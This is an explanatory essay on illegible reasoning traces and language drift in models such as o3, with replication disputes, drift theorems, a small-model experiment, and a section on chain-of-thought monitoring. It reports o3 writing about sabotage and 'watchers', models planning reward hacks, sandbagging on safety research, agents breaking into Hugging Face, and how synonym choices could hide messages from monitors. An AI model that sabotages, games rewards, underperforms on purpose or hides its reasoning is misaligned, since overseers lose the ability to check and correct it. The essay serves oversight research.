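| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
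| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The accuracy scores suggest that Targon's copy was the faulty one. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, 78 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of Novita's. If the strange text had been a useful product of training, the copy that produced it should not have done so much worse. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 itself, so nobody can check either copy against the original.

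*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that another attempt to reproduce the R1 results with Jose's code also found no illegible reasoning. GPT-4o gave consistent scores when it graded the same traces again, so a change in the grader can't explain the difference. But different grading models disagreed, and a poor score sometimes reflected Chinese words that made sense in context.

Jose found the re-run convincing. He replied that faulty servers had contaminated his results and that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims". He wrote that he should have tested how well each company's copy performed instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He still thinks the QwQ experiments are interesting and expects the Qwen models to depend less on the company serving them, though he isn't confident of this.

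The R1 scores are therefore poor evidence of language drift. The QwQ experiments are more useful, but nobody has checked QwQ's servers in the same way. DeepSeek's own report that R1-Zero's output was hard to read doesn't depend on any of these companies. The correction also doesn't affect the o3 findings, because Apollo studied the model in collaboration with OpenAI.

### Is it a shorthand?

In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on AI, lists six possible causes of odd reasoning, including a more efficient language, accidental habits, deliberate concealment and natural drift. The essay is useful mainly because 1a3orn considers what we would observe if each cause were true.

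If the strange words were an efficient shorthand, removing them should hurt the model's performance a lot, and reasoning traces should get shorter as the shorthand develops. OpenAI's models do sometimes write in a clipped style, such as "Many details. Hard." Pressure to save tokens could explain that style, but not a string of repeated words. Schoen also notes that models often copy out an entire question before answering it, although they can already see it, and a strict length penalty would presumably eliminate this copying first.

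Even text that looks like shorthand may not save tokens. In a later essay, 1a3orn examined traces from DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers do penalise length. Given a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". But "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full names. The model was probably imitating people, who save keystrokes by abbreviating.

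These tests don't rule out that some individual words are shorthand. "Watchers" is shorter than "the people who may be evaluating this answer", and o3 used it consistently enough for readers to understand it. Efficiency could explain a word like that, but not most uses of "marinade".

### Is it left over from successful attempts?

1a3orn's second possible explanation is that training rewarded the words by accident. He compares this to an athlete who wins several games in red socks and then always wears them. A model may start repeating itself during a long attempt at a hard problem and still reach the right answer. Training then reinforces the repetition too, as it did the irrelevant paragraphs in the loan experiment.

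Meta has reported something similar in a model trained to write code. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". This is direct evidence that the mechanism can operate in a large model, though it doesn't show that the mechanism produced o3's vocabulary.

On this account, removing the words should do little harm. Jose and Schoen favour a version in which the words have become indirectly useful. Jose suggests that they prompt the model's next step of reasoning but do not express it, and calls them "vestigially useful". Caleb Biddulph, who wrote *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, replied that he had meant "vestigial" to describe reasoning that has no use. He thinks a model may do worse without its usual words only because their absence confuses it, which training on the edited traces would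 help to test.

### Does it help the model to remember or compute?

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens, even meaningless ones, give it more computation before it answers. Schoen mentions experiments in which models did somewhat better when they could produce filler, such as rows of dots. GPT-5's dots might work this way. 1a3orn suggests that filler could also help a model escape a repetitive line of thought by pushing it further back in the text, much as a person might take a walk. The passage in which o3 wrote that it was going insane and then stepped back fits this idea, but o3 might also have got stuck and recovered without the filler's help.

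Schoen finds Google DeepMind's research on recall helpful for understanding o3's apparent memories. Models can recall facts better if they reason first, partly because the extra text gives them more computation and partly because mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to recall. o3 seems to do something similar when it encounters an unfamiliar test and writes about a "memory of glimpsed tasks". It seems to go through things that resemble the test, as a person does when trying to remember which paper contained a result.

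The recollections are often false. Schoen says that o3 will write that it has seen the exact prompt before when it can't have, or attribute a test to the wrong organisation. A loose search through associations could still help with science questions, where the odd words are especially common. But any related words could do this, so the theory doesn't explain why o3 uses "vantage" and "illusions" for so many unrelated subjects.

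### Is it a hidden code?

o3 doesn't seem to be using the words to conceal its plans, because the plans appear in the readable text. In the trace that mentions watchers, o3 writes in plain English that "we can sabotage in more direct way". The words are also more frequent on science questions, where o3 has less to hide, and they are easy to notice. A model could hide information better by choosing between ordinary synonyms. One commenter on 1a3orn's first essay pointed out that a model could call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. A choice among eight words can carry three bits of information, and no reader would notice anything odd.

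Jose thinks a complex code is unlikely because illegible traces were no more accurate than legible ones. That result comes from QwQ and is mainly evidence about whether a code would improve performance. A code could hide information without making the answers better. Schoen estimates that the words are much closer to noise than to a code but carry some signal.

### Did safety training make it worse?

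OpenAI trained o3 in at least two stages, capabilities training and then safety training, which used a method called deliberative alignment. In part of the safety training, the model imitates example traces of reasoning about safety rules, so this stage trains the wording of the traces directly.

Schoen and his colleagues originally studied versions of o3 that had been through both stages. When they later examined traces from before the safety training, they found far fewer repetitions like "disclaim disclaim illusions". The result surprised Schoen, and he now thinks safety training caused most of the repetition, though he doesn't say how. In the negotiation and translation games, continued imitation of text that people had written for each other helped keep the language readable, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how readable the example traces for o3 were.

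The earlier traces are still strange. In one from capabilities training, o3 fills in a survey about which abilities it would like and writes that "there is aid illusions tasks". The odd words had also begun to grow more common and change in meaning by then. Safety training may therefore explain why o3 got stuck on the words, but not where they came from.

Schoen's overall guess is that some words became common by accident, o3 then came to use them in particular ways in certain contexts, and nothing in the training required those uses to be consistent with each other or with English. This combination of explanations fits the evidence better than any single one, especially the mixture of sensible and senseless uses, but it could also fit almost any trace. A stronger test would replace the odd words in o3's traces with plain English, or delete them, and compare the answers. OpenAI could do this,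 but nobody has published such a result.

### Why o3 can't explain its own words

Several people have tried to find out from o3 what the words mean. One user put "disclaim", "marinade" and similar words into a request for a sudoku puzzle. The model ignored them, but it commented on the nonsense when he replaced them with other random words. He suggested that the odd words are meaningless padding. When another user repeated the experiment, o3 barely mentioned the replacement words either, but he could see only summaries of its reasoning, which might have left such comments out. He also asked o3 directly what special meaning five of the words might have, and learned nothing.

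Schoen argues that such experiments are weak evidence of whether the words help. OpenAI's models have separate channels for the user's message, the reasoning and the final reply. Training rewarded o3 for reaching correct answers after using the words in its reasoning, but not for recognising them in a user's message or defining them in a reply. A model can easily learn to use words in its reasoning without learning to recognise or define them elsewhere. Similarly, most native English speakers put "big" before "red" in "a big red house" without being able to state a rule, but that doesn't mean the order is unimportant.

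A confident definition wouldn't settle the matter either, because language models can produce a plausible meaning for almost any phrase. Apollo's researchers had copied the label "aid" into a prompt to make it realistic, and o3 confidently expanded it in one way after another.

### 1a3orn and Schoen on who is at fault

In a second essay, 1a3orn argues that much of what looks like a new language is human language that the reader finds hard. Late in a trace, DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and the spaces after commas, much as people do in hurried notes. It sometimes adds a Chinese phrase meaning "at least" or "therefore". One trace contains a Chinese misspelling that people make when they type by sound, because two characters are both pronounced "dào". A model doesn't type, so it must have learned the mistake from people who do, and there would be no reason for a new language built for efficiency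 to include it. 1a3orn adds that good essayists write far more densely than current models do, so reasoning could become much harder to follow while remaining proper English.

This is convincing for DeepSeek V3.2, but the essay sets o3 aside because it considers that model's strangeness a different kind. In the discussion that followed, 1a3orn said the repetitions in o3 were a weakness or the result of bugs, and that better training would remove them. He suspected that the published examples were the strangest in perhaps a thousand. He thought "watchers" was less of a new language than bored nine-year-olds could invent in five minutes. He also argued that GPT-5 had probably learned from o3's traces, in which case the two models count as only one piece of evidence.

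Schoen replied that meanings drift by default when training rewards only results, and that this drift is enough to make a trace unreliable as evidence of what a model is doing. He said he had never claimed the models were inventing a language. He compared the traces to notes on his phone, which he can use but other people probably couldn't read. He also pointed to the published word counts and to the randomly chosen examples that accompany the selected ones. 1a3orn accepted that the odd words are very common, but still thought researchers had picked the most striking passages.

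They disagree most about why other models write more clearly. Nostalgebraist, who took 1a3orn's side, has read reasoning traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and others, and says none are nearly as strange as o3's. If o3's style were the normal result of reward training, he would expect other companies' models to have developed it by accident. Schoen answered that those companies may have trained their models to produce tidy traces, either directly or by imitating older models trained that way. Anthropic has acknowledged that it accidentally exposed some of its models' reasoning to the reward calculation during training.

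Nostalgebraist objected that this makes Schoen's view untestable, because an unreadable model would count in its favour and a readable one would only show that somebody had intervened. The objection is strong as long as companies keep their training methods secret. But it also applies to the other side, because a defender of reward training can blame any unreadable model on bad engineering. Resolving the dispute requires an experiment in which researchers control all of the training.

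Despite their disagreement, both sides think that the repetitions in the released o3 serve little purpose and that training could probably remove the odd language easily. Schoen is less sure that companies would remove it without also teaching their models to make the reasoning look better than it is.

### Later models

The evidence about later OpenAI models is thin and mixed. METR's excerpts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, still include "marinade" and "illusions". Two traces from GPT-5.2, which appear in a paper on another subject, contain none of the well-known words, but two traces are too few to show that the model has stopped using them. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo found non-Latin script in 0.55 per cent of the model's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The non-Latin words usually made sense in context. Schoen says that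 traces from the newer GPT-5 models are much closer to the polite, orderly English of a chatbot, which makes him suspect that OpenAI has trained the models to reason in that style.

Apollo didn't find this vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. This is unfortunate for research, because outsiders could have edited the vocabulary in that model's traces and measured the effect.

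In 2026, researchers found a way to extract hidden traces from several companies' models, though the companies have since blocked the method. Schoen told Cognitive Revolution that "let's craft" still appears in the newer traces and that the model now uses "gloom" to note that it has no solution. The extracted traces also show that the official summaries can greatly soften the original. In one case, a model wrote that a challenge was annoying, and the summary made it sound excited.

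Users complain that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable invent their own terms during long tasks, but these complaints, like those about Claudish, are about text that users can see. To learn about the hidden reasoning, the public still depends largely on what OpenAI releases and on the impressions of a few readers such as Schoen.

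## Reward against imitation: a controlled test and three theorems

OpenAI keeps most details of o3's training secret, so we can't tell from the strange words in its traces what reward alone does to language. In a preprint of October 2026, Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about how far reward and imitation can move a model from human language, and they compare small models that learned the same task by one method or the other. They conclude that reward training on new kinds of task causes drift, and that developers can't limit the drift without limiting performance. The experiment gives some support to the first claim. The second rests on a theorem that counts some changes as drift even though they don't make a text harder to read.

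### Distance from human language

Write `h(z, y | x)` for the probability that a person given the question `x` would write the trace `z` and then the answer `y`, and `p(z, y | x)` for the model's probability of doing so. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the expected KL divergence from human language to the model:

`drift(p) = E[log(h(z, y | x) / p(z, y | x))]`

The average `E` is over questions and people's written responses to them. Nobody can calculate `h`, so the theorems treat it as a fixed but unknown distribution. They also assume that texts have a limited length and that people and models give every possible text at least a tiny probability.

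With natural logarithms, the unit of drift is the nat. If a model is half as likely as people to write each human solution, its drift is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The usual KL penalty averages over the model's own texts, but this definition averages over human texts, so drift is high when the model is unlikely to write what people write. A model that writes exactly like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most 0.69 nats. Oddly, a model that almost always gives the same clear solution can have a much larger drift, because it almost never writes the many other solutions people give.

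### Reward permits unlimited drift and imitation doesn't

In the theorems, a reward run is any sequence of models, beginning with `p0`, in which the average reward never falls. Theorem 1 concerns the drift of the last model, `p_n`, across all such runs:

`sup drift(p_n) = ∞`

In words, a run can end as far from human language as one likes without losing any reward.

The proof constructs such a run. For each question, take the trace that people are least likely to write and follow it with the answer most likely to be correct. Let `p*` be a model that always writes this pair, and mix it with the starting model:

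`p_n = p0 / (n + 1) + (1 − 1/(n + 1)) · p*`

The mixture's reward is at least as high as that of `p0`, because it is a weighted average of the two models' rewards and `p*` has the highest reward possible. But as `n` grows, every trace except the strange one becomes less likely. At `n` = 999, the mixture is about 1,000 times less likely than `p0` to write a typical human solution, which adds log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the drift. The drift grows without limit as `n` increases.

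The theorem shows that the reward allows such a model, but not that training would produce one. The proof also doesn't depend on the trace being strange. If `p*` always wrote the most typical human solution instead, the drift would still grow without limit, because the mixture would stop writing all the others. By this measure, a model can therefore drift infinitely far even if every sentence it writes is clear.

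Theorem 2 covers imitation. An imitation run is a sequence of models whose average loss on the example texts never rises. For any starting model and any distribution of examples `d`, there is a finite number `gamma` such that every run satisfies

`drift(p_n) ≤ gamma`

The proof splits the drift into two parts:

`KL(h, p_n) = KL(h, d) + E[log(d / p_n)]`

Here `E` is an average over human texts. The first part is the distance from human language to the examples, which training can't change. The second depends on how much less likely a text is under the model than among the examples. Imitation keeps this low on average over the examples, but the formula averages over human texts. Sullivan and Koller relate the two averages using the largest ratio of `h` to `d`, which is finite because there are finitely many possible texts and `d` gives each of them some probability.

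The resulting bound can be enormous. If people write a certain text a billion times as often as the examples contain it, the proof multiplies part of the bound by at least a billion. The bound also exists for examples in any style, including nonsense, so a model can become unreadable by imitating unreadable text. Sullivan and Koller's theorems compare only the worst cases, so, as they point out, a particular imitation run may drift further than a particular reward run on the same task.

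The definition of an imitation run is also somewhat idealised. Real training uses a limited sample, and a model that memorises it can become worse at predicting other texts of the same kind. The theorem doesn't cover runs where this happens.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Theorem 3 has the most serious implications for anyone who wants to read a model's reasoning. Let `M(epsilon)` be the highest average reward available to a model whose drift is at most `epsilon`. Then for every `epsilon` there is a larger limit `delta` such that

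`M(delta) > M(epsilon)`

However generous the limit on drift, a looser one would allow more reward.

To see why, consider a model that always gives the answer most likely to be correct. It earns the highest possible reward, but its drift is infinite because it never gives the other answers that people sometimes give. The best model within any finite drift limit must therefore be a different one. Mixing a little of the first model into it raises its reward. No model within the limit can earn more than the best one, so the mixture must exceed the limit.

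This argument uses only the answers. The definition covers the trace and the answer together, so the drift is the sum of two terms, one for the traces and one for the answers that follow them. A model whose traces match people's plain English exactly can still drift by answering correctly more often than people do.

Suppose that people answer correctly 60 per cent of the time, whichever trace they have written. A model writes the same traces with the same frequencies but is right 99 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers occur in the same proportions as people's. The drift is then

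`0.6 · log(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.18 nats`

At 99.9 per cent accuracy the measured drift is about 2.09 nats, and each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.92. The traces are identical throughout. By this measure, the accurate model has drifted further than the model that writes gibberish half the time.

If drift included only the traces, the theorem would be false, because a model with human traces and perfect answers would have no drift and the highest possible reward. The theorem doesn't address whether a real model could reach those answers without changing its reasoning.

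Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but maintain that this still counts as language drift. They consider a task that people usually get wrong, so human traces mostly contain faulty reasoning leading to wrong answers. If a model wrote the same traces but then gave correct answers, the traces could no longer mean what they meant when people wrote them. The model would in effect have given ordinary words a private meaning, much as the trained speaker and listener did when they used "Mike has a hat" to identify a picture.

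But a model can become more accurate without keeping the faulty traces or inventing new language, by writing the correct human solutions more often. If people solve a problem correctly 60 per cent of the time, a model reaches 99 per cent by writing each correct solution 1.65 times as often as people do and each wrong one a fortieth as often. Every solution it writes is then one that people write, with its usual meaning. The drift is again 1.18 nats, the least possible at that accuracy. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of reweighting as the way to reach a given success rate with the smallest possible change from a starting model.

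The same is true of problems that people rarely solve. If only 1 per cent of human attempts contain the right argument and a model produces it 99 per cent of the time, its drift is about 4.5 nats. Yet people may easily check the argument, since finding a proof is often much harder than following one. The reply about changed meanings therefore doesn't apply to reasoning that is new but readable. The reply is stronger when a solution needs concepts that people don't have, because the model may then need new terms or new uses for old ones. Even then, the model could define its terms, and the theorem doesn't show that doing so would lower the reward.

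Reward training is not the only cause of correct answers after faulty traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to imitate correct solutions to artificial school maths problems. A program could check whether each step used the right quantities. On the hardest problems, which were harder than any in training, accuracy fell to 58 per cent, and 31.6 per cent of the correct answers followed invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities somewhere.

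One of their examples shows how a faulty trace can lead to a correct answer without any word changing its meaning. In this artificial problem, a manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea, for a total of 39 organs. Each marsh also happens to contain 21 manatees. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea gets the right total by a wrong step, even though it uses "manatee" in the ordinary sense. A correct answer after a faulty trace is thus weak evidence that the model is using words in a private sense.

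Sullivan and Koller say they haven't yet tested the third theorem experimentally, and they don't claim to know how much drift a practical task requires. The theorem would hold even if a model needed to drift only slightly to be good enough for any practical purpose.

### Three small models learn school maths

Sullivan and Koller ran the experiment on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with worked solutions written by people. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. These were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers chose weak models so that easy problems, for which human solutions exist, could stand in for the difficult new tasks on which companies train their best models.

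They trained each model to imitate the human solutions and, separately, with RLVR using a variant of GRPO. After choosing the best settings for each method, they repeated the training with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 128 held-out problems.

| Model | Before training, first answer | Before training, last answer | After reward training | After imitation |
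|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 2 | 23 | 32 |
| Gemma | 2 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| Qwen | 41 | 20 | 79 | 63 |

The untrained models have two scores because, after answering the question, they usually generated another one and answered that too. The reward depended on the last answer, so a model could improve simply by learning to stop after the first. An attempt with only one answer counted only towards the last-answer score, so the two scores cover different attempts and can be added together.

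Qwen's combined score was 61 per cent, so learning to stop could account for about two-thirds of its rise from 20 to 79 per cent. Sullivan and Koller call this behaviour sharpening, meaning that training draws out something the model could already do. The combined scores for Llama and Gemma were only 8 and 3 per cent, and both models ended well above that. The researchers take this as a sign that reward training taught them something new.

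To measure how readable the traces were, the researchers cut each one off at ten points, from the beginning to 90 per cent of the way through. Three small chatbot models then predicted the writer's final answer from each fragment. The researchers withheld the question because the models might otherwise have solved the problem themselves. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

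The table shows the area between the curves for the two methods. A negative number means readers guessed better from the imitation-trained models. The matched-accuracy rows compare versions of the models saved when their scores were about equal, because imitation had produced better results than reward for Llama and Gemma and worse results for Qwen.

| Readers | Versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
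|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbot models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three chatbot models | Matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other runs of the same kind | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other runs of the same kind | Matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were harder for the chatbot readers to follow than the imitation-trained ones, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

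The size of these effects is uncertain because the preprint doesn't give the scale of the areas. If the whole trace has length 1, an area of −0.24 means that readers guessed about 27 percentage points worse on average. If each of the nine steps between cuts has length 1, they guessed only about 3 points worse. The smaller figure seems more likely, because the first scale would make Qwen's 0.56 an average difference of about 62 points, and readers can hardly guess anything from the early fragments.

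### What the traces look like

Most of the published examples from the reward-trained models are clumsy but understandable. In one problem, John takes his adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100, with a 30 per cent discount. The imitation-trained Llama subtracted $30 and gave the cost as $70. The reward-trained one began with "The total cost of the dog is $100" and later wrote that the grooming cost $70. The question doesn't say what the dog cost, so Sullivan and Koller see the opening statement as a change in what the words refer to.

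In another trace, a girl has two fewer jewels than a boy who has 25, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". In a different problem, Lily has 50 friends, Amy has 20 more than Lily, and Gemma had to find their total. After reward training, it correctly gave Amy 70, but then gave Lily 100 and added 100 and 20 to get the right total of 120.

These could be early signs of private usage, or just the mistakes of very small models. The imitation-trained Gemma made such mistakes too, writing in a problem about a traffic jam that "15 - 15 = 5 cars" had driven through. Sullivan and Koller say the drift in their models is much less severe than the illegible passages in some leading models.

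The models did rely on their written traces to reach their answers. When the researchers replaced a trace with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell sharply, by about 0.6 to 0.7 for the reward-trained Llama models.

### Problems with the comparison

The experiment compares two ways of training a model, but Sullivan and Koller don't report how well the readers could follow the untrained models. Reward may have made Llama's traces harder to read, or it may have changed them little while imitation made the other set clearer. The human solutions in GSM8K are short and orderly, so models that copy them would probably be easy to follow.

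How well a reader can guess the answer from part of a trace also depends on when information appears. A writer who restates the whole question before calculating anything will score badly at the halfway point, even if every sentence is clear. A correct guess also doesn't show that the reader understands how the writer reached the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, trained a model to estimate from the text how much each step of a trace had improved the chances of success. For traces that led to correct answers, its estimates remained far from the best possible, which suggests that the text only partly reveals which steps mattered.

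The readers were tiny models, with between half a billion and one billion parameters. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a general problem with studies of this kind, which is that a coherent trace may leave out steps that only a stronger reader can fill in. An adult who knows that a discount comes off the price of the grooming would hardly notice the error about the dog, while a small model might fail to follow the trace. Two of the three readers also came from the Llama and Qwen families, so some of the traces may have been familiar to them. A test with people would avoid these problems, and it would be cheap because the traces are short.

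### Can separate runs read each other?

In the lower half of the table, the readers are other training runs of the same model with the same method, instead of chatbots. For example, each reward-trained Llama wrote traces for the other four reward-trained Llamas. This resembles cross-play in Hanabi, where programs from separate training runs often misread each other's hints.

The reward-trained Llama models were worse at reading each other's output than the imitation-trained ones, and the same was true of Gemma. Sullivan and Koller infer that each training run had drifted in a different direction. If so, a developer couldn't rely on a second model with the same training to explain the first model's reasoning. The differing drift would also be evidence that the reward didn't constrain the wording.

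The result doesn't quite establish that the reward-trained runs developed private codes. The five imitation runs all copied the same human solutions, so we would expect them to read each other well. The chatbots also found the reward-trained Llamas and Gemmas harder to follow, so their traces may have been more confused without containing any private usage. To test for a private code like the one in Hanabi, researchers could give each run fragments of its own traces, without the question, and see whether it guessed better from them than other runs trained the same way.

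The Qwen runs showed the opposite result. Those trained by reward read each other's output much better than those trained by imitation did. This makes sense if reward training mainly taught them to stop after the first answer, leaving all five close to the model they started from.

### Do new tasks cause drift?

Sullivan and Koller propose that language drift is a side effect of learning to do something new. If a model can already solve a task, reward training only has to make the successful behaviour more frequent. Otherwise, training has to find new behaviour, and the reward doesn't prevent the model's language from changing along with its mathematics. Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, showed no extra drift, but the other two models did.

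With three models, though, a two-against-one split fits many other explanations. Qwen was also the largest model, the most accurate one and the only one to do better with reward than with imitation. Newness alone also can't explain why Gemma drifted less than Llama, since Gemma began with the lower score. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for training to change it much. This is plausible, but it would mean that drift increases with difficulty up to a point and then decreases, and one dataset with three models can't test that pattern.

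A low starting score doesn't show that a task is new, either. Reward training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one, so the researchers had each model try every problem 64 or 128 times. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success in 64. Training could then raise its accuracy a great deal just by making those solutions more common. Counting how many problems the untrained models could solve in 64 attempts would better show how much they had to learn.

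### RL's Razor

Other research seems to point the opposite way. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reward training tends to stay close to the starting model, while imitation can move it arbitrarily far away. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chatbot on maths, science questions and software tool use, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They then tested it on unrelated tasks. When both kinds of model had improved equally on the new task, the reward-trained models kept nearly all their old abilities, while the imitation-trained ones lost a good deal.

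Shenfeld and colleagues begin their explanation with a procedure that samples outputs from the model and keeps only the correct ones. Suppose a model writes a correct solution in plain English 30 per cent of the time, a correct but oddly worded one 1 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. After the wrong ones are discarded, the plain solutions make up about 97 per cent and the odd ones 3 per cent, still in the ratio of 30 to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original. They also prove that, in an idealised setting, repeated policy-gradient updates lead to the closest successful model that the system can represent, though they note that neural networks don't generally meet the conditions for this.

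This finding is consistent with the theorems about drift, because Sullivan and Koller ask how far a model could move from human language, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues ask how far it tends to move from its starting point. If the starting model writes like a person, staying close to it keeps the text readable. The effect of imitation depends on the examples. People wrote the examples in the GSM8K experiment, but for maths Shenfeld and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek-R1, whose style may have been quite unlike Qwen's. In a small image-classification task, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the model's existing outputs. Training the model to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reward training did.

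Sullivan and Koller use RL's Razor to explain why Qwen didn't drift. For a familiar task, the successful model closest to the starting model does the same things more reliably, whereas for a new task it is further away. Discarding wrong outputs moves a model by `−log(share of outputs that are correct)`, which is about 0.5 nats at Qwen's 61 per cent and 2.5 nats at Llama's 8 per cent.

But greater distance doesn't in itself make the wording stranger, because the ratio of plain to odd solutions stays at 30 to 1 however rare success is. Something else must make the odd ones more common. It could be chance, though nobody has tested this explanation. When only two of 64 attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success a weight of about 5.6, compared with 1 when half succeed. If one of the two happens to contain an odd phrase, training strongly reinforces that phrase. Different runs would pick up different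 phrases, which would fit the results for Llama and Gemma.

Much of the evidence for RL's Razor also comes from tasks that may have been familiar to the models. The language experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues all used Qwen 2.5, the family that showed no drift on GSM8K. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that reward training causes less forgetting, and attributed this to learning from the model's own outputs, not to a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. Reward training with GRPO changed the model less than the alternative they tested, and the model improved in every category. Before this training, the model could already solve about half or more of the problems in several of these areas.

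Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, chose recent tasks that were less familiar to the models, such as navigation puzzles and financial charts. Reward training on these tasks caused substantial forgetting. A KL penalty measured on the new task failed to prevent the forgetting and made the new task harder to learn. This fits the idea that reward training stays close to the starting model mainly when the task is familiar. But the models worked with images as well as text, and the researchers measured lost abilities, which can occur while a model still writes clear English.

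A more direct test would vary how new the task is while keeping the model the same. Researchers could train one copy of Llama by reward alone, and train another to imitate human solutions to the problems before training it by reward. If newness causes drift, the second copy should stay readable during reward training because it already knows the task. They would also need a control, such as a third copy that first imitates human solutions to unrelated problems, because practice in writing clear solutions might keep a model readable whether or not it had learned the task.

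## Whether drift is a safety signal

In 2017 newspapers treated the negotiation bots' odd English as a sign that the bots had hidden intentions. People who worry about unreadable reasoning in current models are often concerned instead that nobody can supervise a system whose reasoning they can't follow. Unreadable text is evidence of hidden intent only if systems with such intent produce it more often than others do, but it removes one means of oversight whether or not the system has anything to hide.

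### Unreadable text as an alarm

Suppose that 1 system in 100 conceals its aims, and that unreadable text appears in 60 per cent of those systems and 30 per cent of the rest. With these invented figures, 10,000 systems would divide as follows:

| | Conceals its aims | Conceals nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text | 60 | 2,970 | 3,030 |
| Readable text | 40 | 6,930 | 6,970 |

An alarm that went off at every unreadable text would be right 60 times in 3,030, or about 2 per cent of the time. Unreadable text would raise the probability of concealment only from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. For the alarm to be right half the time, only about 0.6 per cent of the systems that conceal nothing could produce unreadable text.

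The earlier cases suggest that harmless systems drift much more often than that under some kinds of training. The translation sender that wrote "punk" for a child was rewarded based on German captions, and the Hanabi programs that used colours to stand for card positions were rewarded based on the team's score. Neither had a human overseer to mislead during training, and the reward is enough to explain why their messages drifted. We can't estimate a general rate from these experiments, though, because many of the researchers set out to produce drift.

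The 60 per cent figure is even more of a guess. Strange wording attracts attention, so a system trying to hide something would have reason to write ordinary English. If only 20 per cent of concealing systems produced unreadable text, 0.7 per cent of alarms would be correct, and unreadable text would be slight evidence that a system was not concealing anything.

Models do misbehave in plain English. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models often write in their traces that they are about to exploit a flaw in their reward, with phrases such as "Let's hack". But these examples are a biased sample, because people are more likely to find the plans they can read.

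A weak alarm can still be worth having if each check takes little work. The overseer in the example would examine 3,030 systems to find 60 that conceal their aims, and would miss 40. The alarm would also miss any system whose words had swapped meanings, since its text would look normal.

Drift would be a more informative safety signal if a model's wording changed mainly when it was doing something wrong. OpenAI's o3 doesn't show this pattern, since its odd words were especially common on science questions.

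### What an overseer loses

A reasoning trace is useful to an overseer partly because a hard calculation has to pass through it. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers. An intermediate result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text the model writes. If a network could carry out 50 steps in a row for each token, a calculation of 500 successive steps would need at least ten tokens.

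Korbak and colleagues therefore expect models to write out some of their reasoning in the trace when a task is hard enough. They also expect people to be able to understand it by default, because the models learned language from human text. Language drift would leave the reasoning in the trace but make it unreadable. Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less dependable.

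An overseer who saw only a model's actions could still catch very destructive ones, but would find it harder to tell why a model had done poor work. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms in safety research. Its actions may look just like those of a model that lacks the ability, and its reasoning trace may be the best evidence of the difference.

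Traces can also show that a test isn't measuring normal behaviour. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press survey of this research, reports a November study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one evaluation. They also did so in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of sampled sessions in which people were really using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the suspicion was presumably wrong.

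Investigators used reasoning traces after a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a September 2026 essay, quotes two of the outside investigators. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says they relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, though understanding so many agents was difficult even with it. Parv Mahajan calls the readable traces extremely useful. Readable reasoning didn't make the agents safe, since they still took part in the break-in, but it helped people find out what had happened.

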